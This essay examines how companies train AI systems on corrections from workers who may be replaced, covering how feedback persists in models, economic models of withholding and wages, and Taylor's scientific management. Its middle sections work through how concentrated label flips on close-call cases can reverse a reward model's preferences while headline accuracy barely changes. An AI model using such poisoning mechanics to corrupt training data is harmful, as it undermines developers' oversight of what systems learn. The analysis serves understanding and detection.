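# Training AI on corrections from workers whose jobs it is meant to replace

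## How a worker's correction trains an AI system

Companies that build AI systems for office work train them partly on corrections. A correction is any change, rating, choice or explanation from a person that shows an AI system what it should have done. The people who give corrections for training are called raters, and they may be employees or outside contractors. Raters usually know the job because they do it, so some of them expect to lose work if the system learns it well. A rater who expects this is called a conflicted rater, and has a motive to teach the system less than they know.

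For example, a customer-support team of 20 people might correct an AI system's draft replies about refunds before they go out. One draft turns down a customer who missed the refund deadline while in hospital. The worker who reads it knows that the company makes exceptions for hardship, so they delete the refusal and approve the refund. The company can then use the correction to train the AI system.

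### From one edit to a successor system

*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) follows one such edit, a hardship exception in customer support, through the systems that reuse it. An interaction log records the AI's draft, the worker's answer and who made the change. A quality team reviews the entry and approves it as an example. Engineers then index the example by meaning. At this point the assistant can look it up when a similar request comes in, but the model itself has not changed.

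The AI's draft and the worker's revised answer become a preference pair, which is two answers to the same request with the better one labelled. Engineers use many such pairs to tune an adapter, a small set of extra numerical weights attached to a large model to change its behaviour. They later build the adapter into the assistant that replaces the current one.

At each step it gets harder to find the worker's contribution or take it out again. Ekelhart and colleagues sort the steps into four families:

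- Replicative steps copy the original, as a log does. Anyone with the right records can find the entry and delete it, though stray copies may survive in caches and indexes.
- Derivative steps interpret or compress it. A summary of the case may fuse the worker's judgment with the customer's circumstances and the company's own rules, and then no clean cut separates them.
- Parametric steps absorb it into a model's weights. The company can delete a whole adapter, but it cannot pick one worker's share out of it. Techniques for making a model "unlearn" something are approximate, can damage other abilities and are hard to verify.
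- Propagative steps pass the resulting skill to another system, for instance by training a new model on the old one's outputs. The new model may have the skill without ever having contained the original correction, so deleting the source changes nothing.

A company might promise to erase its logs after ninety days, but erasing them does little to change a model that engineers tuned on them in the second week.

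They call the whole process expertise capture. A worker contributes judgment, the contribution persists in some technical form, and the organisation still controls the result after the worker has gone. They distinguish this from surveillance, such as Meta's recording of employees' screens and keystrokes, because capture continues after the monitoring stops. A worker who regrets having taught the system cannot take the lesson back. Developers also have trouble removing it. A developer who discovers months later that some corrections were slanted can easily drop them from the dataset, but removing their influence from the model probably means training it again.

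### Who gives corrections, and in what form

Ekelhart and colleagues assembled their sequence from published techniques, but at least one company, Airbnb, does something close to it. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 40 support workers annotated more than 5,000 live cases, about 11 a day each on top of their ordinary work. For each case, the worker chose between two AI replies, recorded whether they would use the suggestion and why, and scored the relevance of the documents behind it. They also flagged policies or unrecorded practices that they relied on but the system lacked. The time needed to update the models fell from months to weeks, and a helpfulness score for the replies rose from 0.658 to 0.713.

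Even a plain edit carries several signals. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) use each edit in three ways. The edited text is a demonstration for the model to imitate, and it forms a preference pair with the original draft. Training also tries to reduce the amount of editing needed. They assume that edits are of reasonable quality because the user "has a stake in solving their own problem". That is sensible for someone polishing their own email, but a support worker who wants the current reply to be right may also want future drafts to keep needing a person.

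Other raters have never worked for the company that uses their corrections. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI developers, recruits professionals by the hour to teach and grade AI systems. Fortune (2026) put the average rate in January at $86 an hour and total pay at about $2 million a day. By August, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Much of this work is grading AI output, such as a financial memo or a legal brief, against a detailed scoring guide, or "rubric". Some contractors write the rubrics, a job that Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares to designing the bar exam. A slanted rubric would do more harm than a slanted rating because it would affect every answer the developer scores with it.

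A more recent form is the written "skill" file, a folder of instructions that an AI system loads when a task calls for it. For *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that produces such files from a colleague's chat messages, documents and review comments, originally for teammates who were leaving. When somebody objects that the colleague would not have said it that way, the tool stores the objection as a record of the scene, the wrong response and the correct one. People can read the file, edit it and restore an earlier version, so on Ekelhart and colleagues' scale it is far easier to undo than a tuned model.

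A developer can do without the staff to a surprising degree. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service model at the food-delivery company Meituan on its own failures. An outside AI model inspected the conversations, diagnosed the failures and constructed the repairs, while people fixed faulty tools and approved each release. Over five rounds, the rate of confirmed failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, which the new model was meant to replace. But the inspection relied on the company's written procedures, so the case for asking workers is strongest in situations those procedures don't cover.

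### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A refund manual may let staff waive the deadline "in cases of serious hardship" without specifying how serious the hardship must be, or how to recognise a customer who is too embarrassed to mention a hospital stay. Experienced workers can make these judgements anyway. Their skill is tacit knowledge, which they can use but have not written down and might be unable to put into words.

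The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even believe a wrong explanation. Medical students can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook, but they cannot use them until they have practised at the bedside. Polanyi granted that motion studies, which break a skill into its elementary movements, can reveal some of this knowledge. He thought them always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the movements must still discover the knack of combining them.

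Corrections avoid part of this problem because workers can do the job without explaining how, and the system looks for the pattern in hundreds of their decisions. Autor's *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* describes machine learning as an attempt to infer from human examples the rules that people apply without explicitly understanding them. There is some evidence that this works in customer support. Ekelhart and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of more than 5,000 support workers, whose employer gave them an assistant trained on the conversations of successful colleagues. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices gained most, as one would expect if the assistant had picked up know-how they lacked.

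In the Airbnb pilot, workers' annotations of missing knowledge reached 76.5% agreement with reviewers' checks when made during a conversation, but only 63.9% when made after it had ended. Zhao and colleagues used an AI model to filter annotations but did not let it create the missing-knowledge ones, which they thought needed operational nuance. The developer therefore depends most on workers for the annotations it is least able to check.

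### How choices become scores

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that a rater may have no idea whether a reply deserves 7.3 or 8.1 out of ten and still be confident about which of two replies is better. Developers therefore ask raters to choose between replies and use the resulting preference pairs to train a reward model, which scores individual replies. Those scores then guide the training of the system that talks to customers.

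The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Write s(a) and s(b) for the scores of answers a and b, and d for the gap s(a) − s(b). The chance that a rater prefers a to b is the logistic function of that gap:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 2.20 gives the higher-scoring option a 90% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

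Now suppose that some labels are wrong. If p is the true share of choices for answer a, and a fraction ε of the labels gets flipped at random, the share that shows up in the data is

observed share = ε + (1 − 2ε) × p

a formula that *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses to estimate flip rates. Say that careful raters would prefer the hardship exception to the refusal 90% of the time, and that 10% of all labels are flipped by accident. The observed share is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90, or 82%. The learned gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.52. The reward model is less sure of itself than it ought to be, but it still scores the exception above the refusal, and statistical methods can correct for flips of this kind.

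Flipped labels do more damage when they are concentrated in one kind of case. Suppose all the refund labels are correct, but 60% of the labels on hardship exceptions are reversed. The observed share for hardship exceptions is then 0.60 − 0.20 × 0.90, or 42%. The gap becomes −0.32, so the reward model scores the refusal higher. If hardship cases make up one case in twenty, this requires flipping only 3% of all labels. The same number of flips spread evenly would have lowered the observed share from 90% to about 88%.

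The calculation treats hardship cases as if the reward model scored them in isolation. A real model applies what it learns on one topic to others, so honest refund labels might partly correct the hardship scores, or the damage might spread to other topics. Experiments do support the general picture. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on a public set of preference pairs after swapping some of the labels. The average score gap halved once about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger. Accuracy at picking the better answer, which developers normally watch, dropped by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were swapped. Wu then tested where the swaps mattered most, swapping 30% of the labels each time. Swaps on the clearest pairs left most of the signal intact, but swaps on the closest calls nearly destroyed it, and hardship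 exceptions include many close calls.

### Conflicted corrections and honest mistakes

A conflicted rater can act on the conflict in several ways, which leave different traces. Withheld feedback is a correction or reason that the rater could give but leaves out. For example, the worker approves the hospital patient's refund but leaves the box for reasons empty. Degraded feedback is vaguer or less careful than the rater could make it. The worker might write "special case" instead of explaining that a discharge letter covered the date of the deadline. Strategic feedback pushes the system where the rater wants it to go, whether or not that is right. A worker might mark refusals as better so that the system keeps failing at hardship cases and the company keeps employing people to handle them. Feedback can also be strategic when the motive is kinder, as when a worker marks every generous answer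 as better because the company seems too hard on its customers.

Many bad labels have ordinary causes. Raters get tired, click the wrong button or misread the policy, and they also disagree in good faith. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments made under time pressure and ambiguity, on which two reasonable people may differ. People can be unreliable even about their own choices. Wu asked 50 participants to pick the better of two AI answers and then, on some trials, showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants did not notice the switch in 91% of those trials, and many justified a choice they had never made.

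A correction is conflicted, rather than an honest mistake, if the rater would have labelled the case differently had their job been safe. This can't be determined from a single label, because a mark in favour of refusing the hospital patient looks the same whether it came from exhaustion, a strict reading of the policy or a wish to see the system fail. Patterns across many labels help somewhat. Fatigue should cause errors on routine refunds about as often as on hardship cases, whereas a strategic rater would concentrate on the cases that protect their job. But honest disagreement is also more common on hardship cases, because they are more ambiguous, so a manager who treats every odd label on them as sabotage will accuse many honest people.

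Incomplete corrections can weaken training even when every correction is right. Misra and colleagues used an AI model to simulate two kinds of user, one who fixed everything they disliked in a draft and one who fixed only a random part of it. On a summarising task, the untrained system's drafts had an edit score of about 0.95, where lower means less editing was needed. Training by imitation on the full edits reduced the score to 0.54. Training on the partial edits reduced it only to 0.93, although those edits moved drafts towards the same ideal. Combining imitation with preference pairs recovered much of the loss, with scores of 0.21 from full edits and 0.36 from partial ones. On an email task, the gap between full and partial edits was smaller. The simulated users had no motive to hold back, so these figures show the effect of incomplete edits, whatever the reason for them.

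Withheld labels are even harder to detect than flipped ones. If the exception is truly preferred in 90 of 100 hardship cases and workers flip 60% of the labels, about 42 labels favour the exception, which anyone who knows the policy would find strange. If the workers instead withhold 60 labels at random, about 36 of the remaining 40 favour the exception. The share is still 90%, with a gap of 2.20, and every remaining label can be sincere. If the workers withhold the difficult cases, the remaining labels may look cleaner than before, and the reward model has to extrapolate to the requests on which the company most needs a person.

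Some systems turn a worker's silence into a false signal. In Misra and colleagues' scheme, an unedited draft has a cost of zero, so the training process treats any draft a worker lets through as approved. If the draft was a wrong refusal, a reviewer who reads the case may notice, and the customer may complain. But a worker can reject the draft and properly grant the exception without ever mentioning the unwritten practice behind the decision. The customer has the refund and the log is accurate, so a reviewer who checks every label will find nothing to correct.

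## When a worker gains by holding back

A worker who grants the hardship exception but keeps quiet about the practice behind it loses nothing that day. Whether the silence benefits them later depends on their stake, which is what they stand to gain or lose if the AI system learns the job. Economists have recently tried to work out how large such stakes are. In two of their models, workers have a reason to hold back, but training an AI system raises wages in one and lowers them in the other.

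### Shirking, cooperating and obstructing

*Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) starts from an older explanation of why firms pay more than they need to. A manager can't watch everyone, so a worker could take the wage and do nothing. The threat of dismissal only works on someone with something to lose, so the firm makes the job worth more to the worker than their next best option. The difference is called rent.

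They then add an AI system that learns the job from the person doing it, which leaves the worker with three options:

- Shirk, which takes no effort, produces nothing and teaches the system nothing.
- Cooperate, which means doing the job in a way the system can learn from. When training is complete, the job ends.
- Obstruct, which means doing the job just as well while leaving the system little to learn from. Their examples include leaving exceptions unlabelled and dealing with customers on unrecorded channels.

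The firm sometimes catches shirkers and obstructers, and dismisses them. Everyone is risk-neutral, and a worker without a job gets nothing.

The wage that the firm has to pay follows from these assumptions. An income of x dollars a month that stops at a rate of q a month is worth x / (r + q) today, where r is the monthly discount rate. Let w be the wage, c the cost to the worker of making an effort, and s the rate at which the firm catches shirkers. Without AI, an honest worker keeps the job indefinitely and it is worth (w − c) / r to them. A shirker saves the effort but loses the job at rate s, so for them it is worth w / (r + s). Honest work is at least as good as shirking if

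w ≥ c(r + s) / s

With AI, a cooperating worker also loses the job eventually, because training finishes at some rate m. Cooperation is worth (w − c) / (r + m). A shirker teaches the system nothing and so faces only the risk of getting caught. The wage now has to satisfy

w ≥ c(r + s) / (s − m)

Suppose that effort costs a support worker $4,000 a month, the monthly discount rate is 0.01, and the firm catches a shirker after two months on average, so s is 0.5. Without AI, the firm has to pay $4,080 a month, and the job is worth $8,000 to the worker. Now suppose the firm starts training an AI system to replace the worker, which takes ten months on average, so m is 0.1. This raises the wage to $5,100 a month and the value of the job to $10,000, so the worker gains $2,000.

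This happens because dismissal has become a weaker threat. A shirker used to swap a permanent job for one that lasts two months. Now the honest worker's job is temporary as well, so there is less to lose by shirking, and the firm has to make up the difference in pay. The faster the system learns, the more it has to pay:

| Average time to train the system | Wage needed per month | Value of the job to the worker |
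|---|---|---|
| No AI system | $4,080 | $8,000 |
| 20 months | $4,533 | $8,889 |
| 10 months | $5,100 | $10,000 |
| 5 months | $6,800 | $13,333 |
| 2.5 months | $20,400 | $40,000 |

If the system would finish training as fast as the firm catches shirkers, no wage is high enough to stop the worker from holding back. Well before training gets that fast, speeding it up raises the worker's rent by more than it raises the total gain to the worker and the firm, so a firm that pays only wages may choose to train slowly. Gans and Landry call this the rent limit.

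The higher wage can also create or destroy jobs. Suppose a worker would produce $4,050 a month, slightly less than the $4,080 it takes to get honest work from them. Without AI, the firm doesn't hire. With the ten-month system, it pays $5,100 and loses $1,050 a month, which is worthwhile if the finished system is worth more than $10,500. Gans and Landry find that a system that learns quickly can eliminate a job it never automates. The firm won't pay the very high wage, so it hires nobody, and the system has no one to learn from.

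### Why higher pay does not stop obstruction

An obstructer makes the same effort and draws the same wage as a cooperator, and only the way the job ends is different. If the firm catches obstruction at rate o, obstructing is worth (w − c) / (r + o), compared with (w − c) / (r + m) for cooperating, where m is the rate at which training ends the job. The worker therefore cooperates only if m is no greater than o, a condition Gans and Landry call the obstruction limit.

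The wage doesn't affect whether a worker gains by holding back, because a raise makes the job more worth keeping whether the worker cooperates or obstructs. Suppose the firm takes 20 months on average to notice that a support worker is leaving out reasons. If the job pays $5,100 a month and training takes ten months, cooperating is worth $10,000 to the worker and obstructing about $18,300. Doubling the wage would widen the gap. To remove the incentive to obstruct, the firm can get better at catching obstruction or stretch training to 20 months.

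It could also pay the worker when training finishes. Suppose the firm keeps the wage at $4,080 and adds a completion bonus of $8,000, which is what the job was worth without AI. Each month a cooperating worker earns $80 more than the effort costs them, and has about a one-in-ten chance of receiving the bonus. Together these are worth

(80 + 0.1 × 8,000) / (0.01 + 0.1) = $8,000

Shirking at that wage is also worth $8,000, so the firm doesn't need to raise pay. Obstructing is worth only about $1,300 if the firm takes 20 months to notice. The worker no longer cares when training finishes, since they swap a job worth $8,000 for $8,000 in cash. The firm can therefore train as fast as it can.

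The bonus ends the slowdown, but it also shifts the worker's extra $2,000 to the firm. A bigger bonus isn't necessarily better for the worker. With a $12,000 bonus, the firm could cut the wage to $3,570 and still deter shirking, and the whole package would be worth only $7,000. Anyone negotiating for the workers should therefore consider the wage and the bonus together.

The worker also has to believe the firm will pay the bonus. Gans and Landry point out that the firm gains by denying that a particular worker's cooperation completed the system. By then it has the system and no longer needs the worker. It can also say that training isn't finished, since there is always another kind of refund to learn. To a worker who thinks there is an even chance of payment, a promise of $8,000 is worth $4,000, and the firm would have to raise the wage to $4,590 to make up for it. In a team of 20, it is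 even harder to tell whose corrections completed the system.

### How far the obstruction model fits a real team

The prediction that workers gain depends on the firm raising their pay. Gans and Landry assume that the firm sets the wage at hiring, knowing that the worker will train the system. But many raters already had the job when the training began. If their employer announces the ten-month system and leaves the wage at $4,080, cooperating is worth only $727 to them, while shirking is still worth $8,000. Real workers don't all stop working when they hear of such a plan, since they also care about customers, references and doing a good job, but an employer who wants their cooperation at the old wage is still asking a lot of them.

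The model assumes that unemployment is worth nothing, which matters less than it seems because the result depends on how much better this job is than the alternative. A more serious simplification is that training ends the job completely. A support team might shrink from 20 people to six, and a worker who expects to be among the six could have good reason to teach well. The model also leaves out strategic feedback. An obstructer teaches the system nothing, but a worker could also teach it something false by marking wrong refusals as better.

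The distinction between doing the job and teaching it fits corrections well, since a worker can grant a refund properly without giving the reason.

### Withholding to protect later wages

Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, study a worker who expects to stay but will have to renegotiate pay after the system has learned. In each of their model's two periods, the firm negotiates pay with each worker separately, and then the workers decide how much of their knowledge to use where the firm can record it. The firm trains an AI system on the first period's records. In the second period, it can use that system instead if a worker rejects its offer.

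The model restricts contracts in two ways. The firm can't pay for particular pieces of knowledge, because it doesn't yet know what its skilled workers know. Also, neither side can commit in the first period to a wage in the second.

Suppose that each of the 20 support workers produces $10,000 of value a month, and that bargaining splits the gain from an agreement equally. Without AI the firm gets nothing from an empty position, so all $10,000 is at stake and the wage is $5,000. Now suppose that the trained system could produce $4,000 a month in that position without the worker. An agreement adds only $6,000 to what the firm would have anyway, and the wage falls to $3,000. In general,

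later wage = g × (v − a), or zero if a is greater than v

where g is the worker's share in bargaining, v is what the worker produces and a is what the AI system would produce in their place. The worker does the same job as before and does it equally well. They are paid less because the firm now has an alternative.

A worker who foresees this will compare the later loss with the effort of withholding knowledge. Cullen and colleagues assume that keeping knowledge off the record takes some effort, such as moving conversations to private channels or doing work where no one logs it. If one worker's knowledge were the system's only source, sharing it all would later cost that worker $2,000 a month. The worker would withhold it unless doing so took a lot of effort or they cared little about the future. This incentive resembles the ratchet effect, in which employers raise the target for workers who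 show how fast they can go.

In this model, a worker who withholds knowledge hurts the firm twice, by giving the system less to learn from and by producing less today. If workers lose nothing by withholding, they contribute nothing in the first period. The system then learns nothing, and the firm and every worker end up worse off than if the technology didn't exist. Both sides could be better off if the firm committed not to train on its workers' data. Real support workers wouldn't stop using everything they know, so this result is best read as a proof that the technology can do more harm than good.

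### Who owns the records

In the calculation above, the firm owns the records, as is usual in the United States. Cullen and colleagues compare this with two alternatives. Under individual ownership, a worker who doesn't reach an agreement withdraws their own data. Under collective ownership, the workers bargain together, and without an agreement the firm can't use anyone's data.

Workers who individually own their records no longer have a reason to hold back. They take the records with them when they leave, so a worker's own records can no longer strengthen the firm's position against that worker. Individual ownership was also the most popular policy among the workers Cullen and colleagues surveyed, but it can leave all workers worse off than if there were no AI.

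Suppose that the 20 support workers know the same things, so the system needs to learn from only one of them. If one worker refuses the firm's offer and withdraws her data, the system can still produce $4,000 a month in her place, because it has the other 19 workers' data. Her wage is $3,000, just as it would be if the firm owned all the data. Each of her colleagues is in the same position. Withdrawing one worker's data makes no difference when the others have shared theirs, so each worker who shares weakens the others' threat to withdraw. Cullen and colleagues prove that this can happen with as few as three identical workers, even if the workers have all the bargaining power.

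When the workers bargain together, the firm can't use one worker's data against another. The table shows the later monthly wage in the example if the system is worse than the workers and if it is better.

| Who owns the records | AI produces $4,000 | AI produces $12,000 | Do workers share what they know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | $5,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| The firm | $3,000 | $0 | They have reason to withhold |
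| Each worker | $3,000 | $0 | Yes |
| The workers together | $5,000 | $6,000 | Yes |

The figures for firm ownership show what happens if workers share everything anyway. If they hold back instead, the system is worse and their later wages fall less. Under collective ownership, workers gain only when the system produces more than at least some of them do, because otherwise it adds nothing to output.

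Perfectly interchangeable knowledge is an extreme case. If each of the 20 workers instead contributed an equal and separate part of the system's ability, a worker who withdrew would reduce what the system could produce from $4,000 to $3,800. Her later wage would be $3,100, still well below $5,000. A worker who was the only one to understand hardship cases would have far more bargaining power.

In practice, individual ownership might protect workers even less than in the model, which assumes that the firm can remove one person's data cleanly. The hardship example in Ekelhart and colleagues' work showed that a firm can do this with a log entry, but not with a tuned model unless it trains the model again. For collective ownership, the model treats the workers as a single union that cares about their total pay, but a union has to divide the money, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that its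 most and least skilled members may disagree about how. The main conclusions survived revision. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, a summary of the March 2026 version, repeats both the warning about individual sales and the case for bargaining together.

### Why the models disagree about wages

Gans and Landry predict a higher wage and Cullen and colleagues a lower one, largely because they consider wages set at different times. In Gans and Landry's model, the firm sets pay before the system has learned anything, while the firm still needs the worker's effort and cooperation. In Cullen and colleagues' model, the wage that falls is one the firm and the worker negotiate after the system has learned, when the firm could use it in the worker's place.

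Gans and Landry note that both effects could occur in the same deployment. The refund team might earn extra for ten months while it corrected drafts. The firm might then keep six people for difficult cases but offer them less than they used to earn, because the system could handle many of those cases fairly well. Workers who expected that lower offer would want more money while they were correcting drafts. If the developer had budgeted only for the first stage, the corrections would get worse as the next pay round approached.

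The models also differ on whether holding back lowers a worker's output. It does in Cullen and colleagues' model, so a manager who watched productivity might notice, but it doesn't in Gans and Landry's. Gans and Landry point out that the most common forms of withholding in Cullen and colleagues' survey were communicating off the record and writing less detailed documentation, neither of which has to reduce output. So when a worker who corrects an AI serves customers well, that is only weak evidence that they are teaching the AI well.

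### One rater among twenty

Gans and Landry's model has one worker, who can stop training altogether by obstructing it. In a team of 20, the other 19 would carry on. Suppose all 20 contribute equally and would complete training in ten months on average. If one of them obstructs, the completion rate falls from 0.1 to 0.095 a month. That worker keeps the job barely any longer and may get caught. The worker gains from obstructing only if the firm would take more than 200 months on average to notice, whereas a sole worker would gain if the firm took more than ten.

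The gain from being replaced nearly disappears as well. The firm has to pay $4,889 a month to deter shirking because the job is still temporary, but the job is worth only about $8,080 to each worker, compared with $8,000 without AI. The large gain in the original example goes to a worker whose cooperation is essential to the system.

Bargaining over later wages gives a similar result. If each of the 20 workers supplies an equal part of what the system learns, one worker's sharing reduces their own later wage by $100 a month and the other 19 workers' wages by a total of $1,900. Someone acting alone has reason to ignore the $1,900, and may decide that protecting $100 isn't worth the bother of keeping conversations off the record. A group that acts together will count the full $2,000.

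Each worker would like the others to withhold but has little reason to do it personally, a free-rider problem that works in the developer's favour. The motive to withhold is strongest for a sole expert or an organised group. Training can still be possible with a union, because workers who can withhold together can also agree terms together. In Cullen and colleagues' model, that is the arrangement under which workers share everything and don't lose by it.

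A large team does not guarantee cooperation either. Suppose the system copies whichever worker teaches it best, and withholding costs each worker the equivalent of $50 a month. If everyone else is sharing, a worker can't protect their later wage by withholding, so they save the $50 and share too. If everyone else is withholding, sharing would lower the worker's later wage by $2,000, so they withhold too. Both situations are stable. Cullen and colleagues show more generally that when workers' knowledge overlaps, each has more reason to share the more the others have already shared. Two teams with identical pay and prospects could therefore behave quite differently, depending on what each worker expects their colleagues to do.

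### When one person trains their own double

Free riding can't help a developer who wants to copy one particular person. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025) models a worker who can train an "AI twin", a system that imitates how that worker does the job. Training has no direct downside for the worker and may make the job easier. The manager sees how much training the worker has done and then offers a contract.

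The manager can observe whether the work turned out well but not how hard the worker tried. Let p be the chance of a good result when the worker makes an effort alongside the twin, and q the chance when the twin is left to itself. To make effort worthwhile, the manager pays c / (p − q) for a good result and nothing for a bad one. After subtracting the cost of effort, the worker's expected gain is

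c × q / (p − q)

Suppose effort costs the worker $4,000, and the chance of a good result is 90% with that effort and 30% without it. The worker gains $2,000. If training raises the chance with effort to 99% and leaves the other at 30%, results improve but the worker's gain drops to about $1,740. If training instead raises the chances to 95% and 50%, the gain rises to about $4,440, because a good result is now weaker evidence that the worker tried and the manager has to pay more to ensure that effort. Wu and Sundararajan therefore reach the odd conclusion that a worker who thinks ahead will train the twin only when it improves faster alone than in partnership with them.

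That worker is also taking a risk. In the first situation, the manager pays for human effort if a good result is worth at least $10,000 more than a bad one. Once the twin succeeds half the time by itself, the difference has to be at least about $18,800. The difference would never be that large for routine refunds, so the manager would let the twin work alone.

Making the job easier doesn't solve the problem, because it also lowers what the manager has to pay. With chances of 90% and 30%, cutting the cost of effort from $4,000 to $3,000 would reduce the worker's gain from $2,000 to $1,500. Wu and Sundararajan find that workers have the most reason to train a twin when a manager can easily check its output but a person can't easily improve it. They class customer service output as easy to check and easy to improve, so a support worker's incentives are mixed.

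In a two-period version of the model, short-sighted workers may train their twins too well and lose their jobs to them. The risk is greatest where training immediately raises productivity the most. A developer may therefore get excellent corrections from workers who haven't realised they could lose their jobs, but should expect fewer once they do.

### Questions for judging a rater's stake

None of these models tells a developer how large a particular rater's stake is, but they do suggest what to ask.

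- How much better is this job than the rater's next best option? A student who plans to leave in the summer may lose very little. A support worker of fifteen years, in a town with no similar employer, may lose most of their income. Both can be correcting the same drafts.

- What does the rater expect to happen to the job when the system works? Their belief affects the corrections even if it is mistaken. A promise of no redundancies doesn't settle the question either, because the job may survive in a worse form. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes adequate work much easier and excellent work only a little easier. Firms then find it more expensive to motivate careful work and may replace well-paid jobs that rely on judgement with low-paid, standardised ones. Where adoption needs workers' cooperation, they expect the strongest resistance in the good jobs.

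- When will the firm next set the rater's pay? If it will do so after the system has learned, and nothing protects the wage, the rater has a reason to withhold even if their job is secure.

- Who else could teach the same thing? Any of the 20 support workers can correct a routine refund. If only two of them know how the company treats bereaved customers, those two have a much larger effect on what the system learns, and on their own prospects.

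- Can the raters act together? They may have a union, but a group chat or a respected senior colleague could be enough. If so, the developer should estimate the stake of the whole group, and has someone to negotiate with.

- How soon would anyone notice that the rater was holding back? The answer matters relative to the speed of training. If the system will be ready in three months and an audit of missing reasons takes six, a sole expert who stays quiet will usually keep the job longer than one who helps.

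- Does the rater benefit from better drafts in the meantime? Someone who has to use the system every day gains from teaching it to handle tedious requests. The same person may still keep the hardship cases to themselves.

- Whose work depends on this rater's? *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) models workers who act in sequence, where one person's shirking can lead those after them to shirk too. If AI is likely to replace someone late in the sequence, shirking has fewer consequences for the people before them, and the firm has to pay more to keep them working. A plan to automate the final check on refunds could therefore weaken the incentives of workers whose own jobs are safe.

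## What workers did when managers tried to record their skills

Long before companies could train AI systems on their workers, managers timed factory workers with stopwatches and tried to write down how they did their jobs. Many workers responded by hiding what they could do. Several researchers took factory jobs and saw this firsthand, so they provide more direct evidence of hidden skill than economists' models do.

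### Taylor's explanation of slow work

The best known of these managers was Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who reorganised factories under a system he called scientific management. In *Shop Management* (1911), which he first presented to fellow engineers in 1903, Taylor described "soldiering", American workers' term for working slowly on purpose while appearing busy. He attributed some of it to a natural liking for an easy pace, but most of it to careful calculation by workers who wanted to keep their employers from knowing how fast a job could be done.

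By his account, employers had a fixed idea of what each class of worker ought to earn in a day. They judged how fast a job could go mainly from memory, casual observation or the quickest time on record. A worker who set a new record earned more for a while, until the employer cut the price per piece or demanded the new speed for the old wage. This hurt everyone else on the job too, so older workers taught newcomers to hold back and put pressure on those who wouldn't. After two or three cuts, some workers even limited the output of machines that could have produced more with no extra effort from them.

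Taylor illustrated the problem with two imaginary workers, Smart and Honest, on a bonus plan popular at the time. The plan took the quickest recorded time for a job as the standard and paid workers about a third of any wages they saved by beating it. Both men earn 20 cents an hour and start a new job that takes an hour at full speed. Smart spends four hours on it the first time, and Honest spends an hour and a half. Later they both do it in an hour. Smart has saved 60 cents in wages, so he earns 40 cents for the hour, while Honest has saved only 10 and earns about 23. Taylor expected most of the shop to copy Smart. A developer who paid support workers for improving on their first month of corrections would give them the same reason to hold back at first.

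Taylor did think many workers were wrong to believe that faster work would put others in their trade out of a job. He pointed to shoemaking, where machines had made shoes so cheap that demand soared and the industry employed relatively more people than before. But growth in a trade doesn't protect every worker in it. Taylor recommended giving almost any repetitive job to a trained labourer instead of a skilled mechanic, for more than a labourer's wage but less than a mechanic's. A mechanic who explained his work to Taylor therefore had good reason to worry that a labourer would soon be doing it.

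In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) proposed that managers collect workers' "traditional knowledge", time the different methods, pick the quickest and teach it to everyone. He wrote that a large factory might contain twenty or thirty trades, whose members had learned by word of mouth and had perhaps fifty or a hundred ways of doing each part of a job. Even foremen who had once been excellent workers knew much less than the workforce as a whole. Once managers had timed the work themselves, they would know how long a job took, and workers could no longer deceive them by deliberately working slowly, a practice known as "soldiering".

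In return, workers would get a permanent raise of 30% to 100%, depending on the work. Routine machine work needed about 30% more than the going rate, and difficult machining 70% to 80%. Taylor warned that if the raise was too small, most workers would go back to their old speed and pay. He reported that at least 50,000 Americans worked under his system, that output had doubled on average, and that there had never been a strike. His figures deserve some caution because he made his living from the system, and workers under it went on strike in August of the same year.

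### The strike at Watertown

The strike took place at Watertown Arsenal, a US Army factory near Boston. General William Crozier, who ran the army's arsenals, had known Taylor for years. According to *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* (2020), a Swedish essay on the strike, officers had already tried Taylor's methods in several arsenals with hardly any resistance from workers. At Watertown, a time-study man took his stopwatch into the foundry, and the moulders agreed not to work while being timed. When one moulder refused to let him time the job, the arsenal dismissed the moulder and the others walked out. They came back after about a week, once they expected an official inquiry.

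These moulders openly objected to being timed, rather than soldiering (deliberately working slowly) while the stopwatch ran. They objected before anyone had used the measurements to cut their pay. Congress called Taylor to testify, and from 1915 it barred the army from spending money on stopwatch studies and on bonuses tied to them. The ban lasted more than thirty years.

A federal commission on industrial relations asked the economist Robert Hoxie to find out how scientific management worked in practice. Hoxie visited about 35 workplaces with one adviser who represented management and another from the moulders' union. He found that time study, though called scientific, depended heavily on judgement. Someone had to choose which worker to time and how much to allow for fatigue and delay, and these choices affected workers' tasks and pay. He also took seriously the unions' complaint that managers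 were collecting craft knowledge and handing it back as instructions, which made skilled workers easier to replace.

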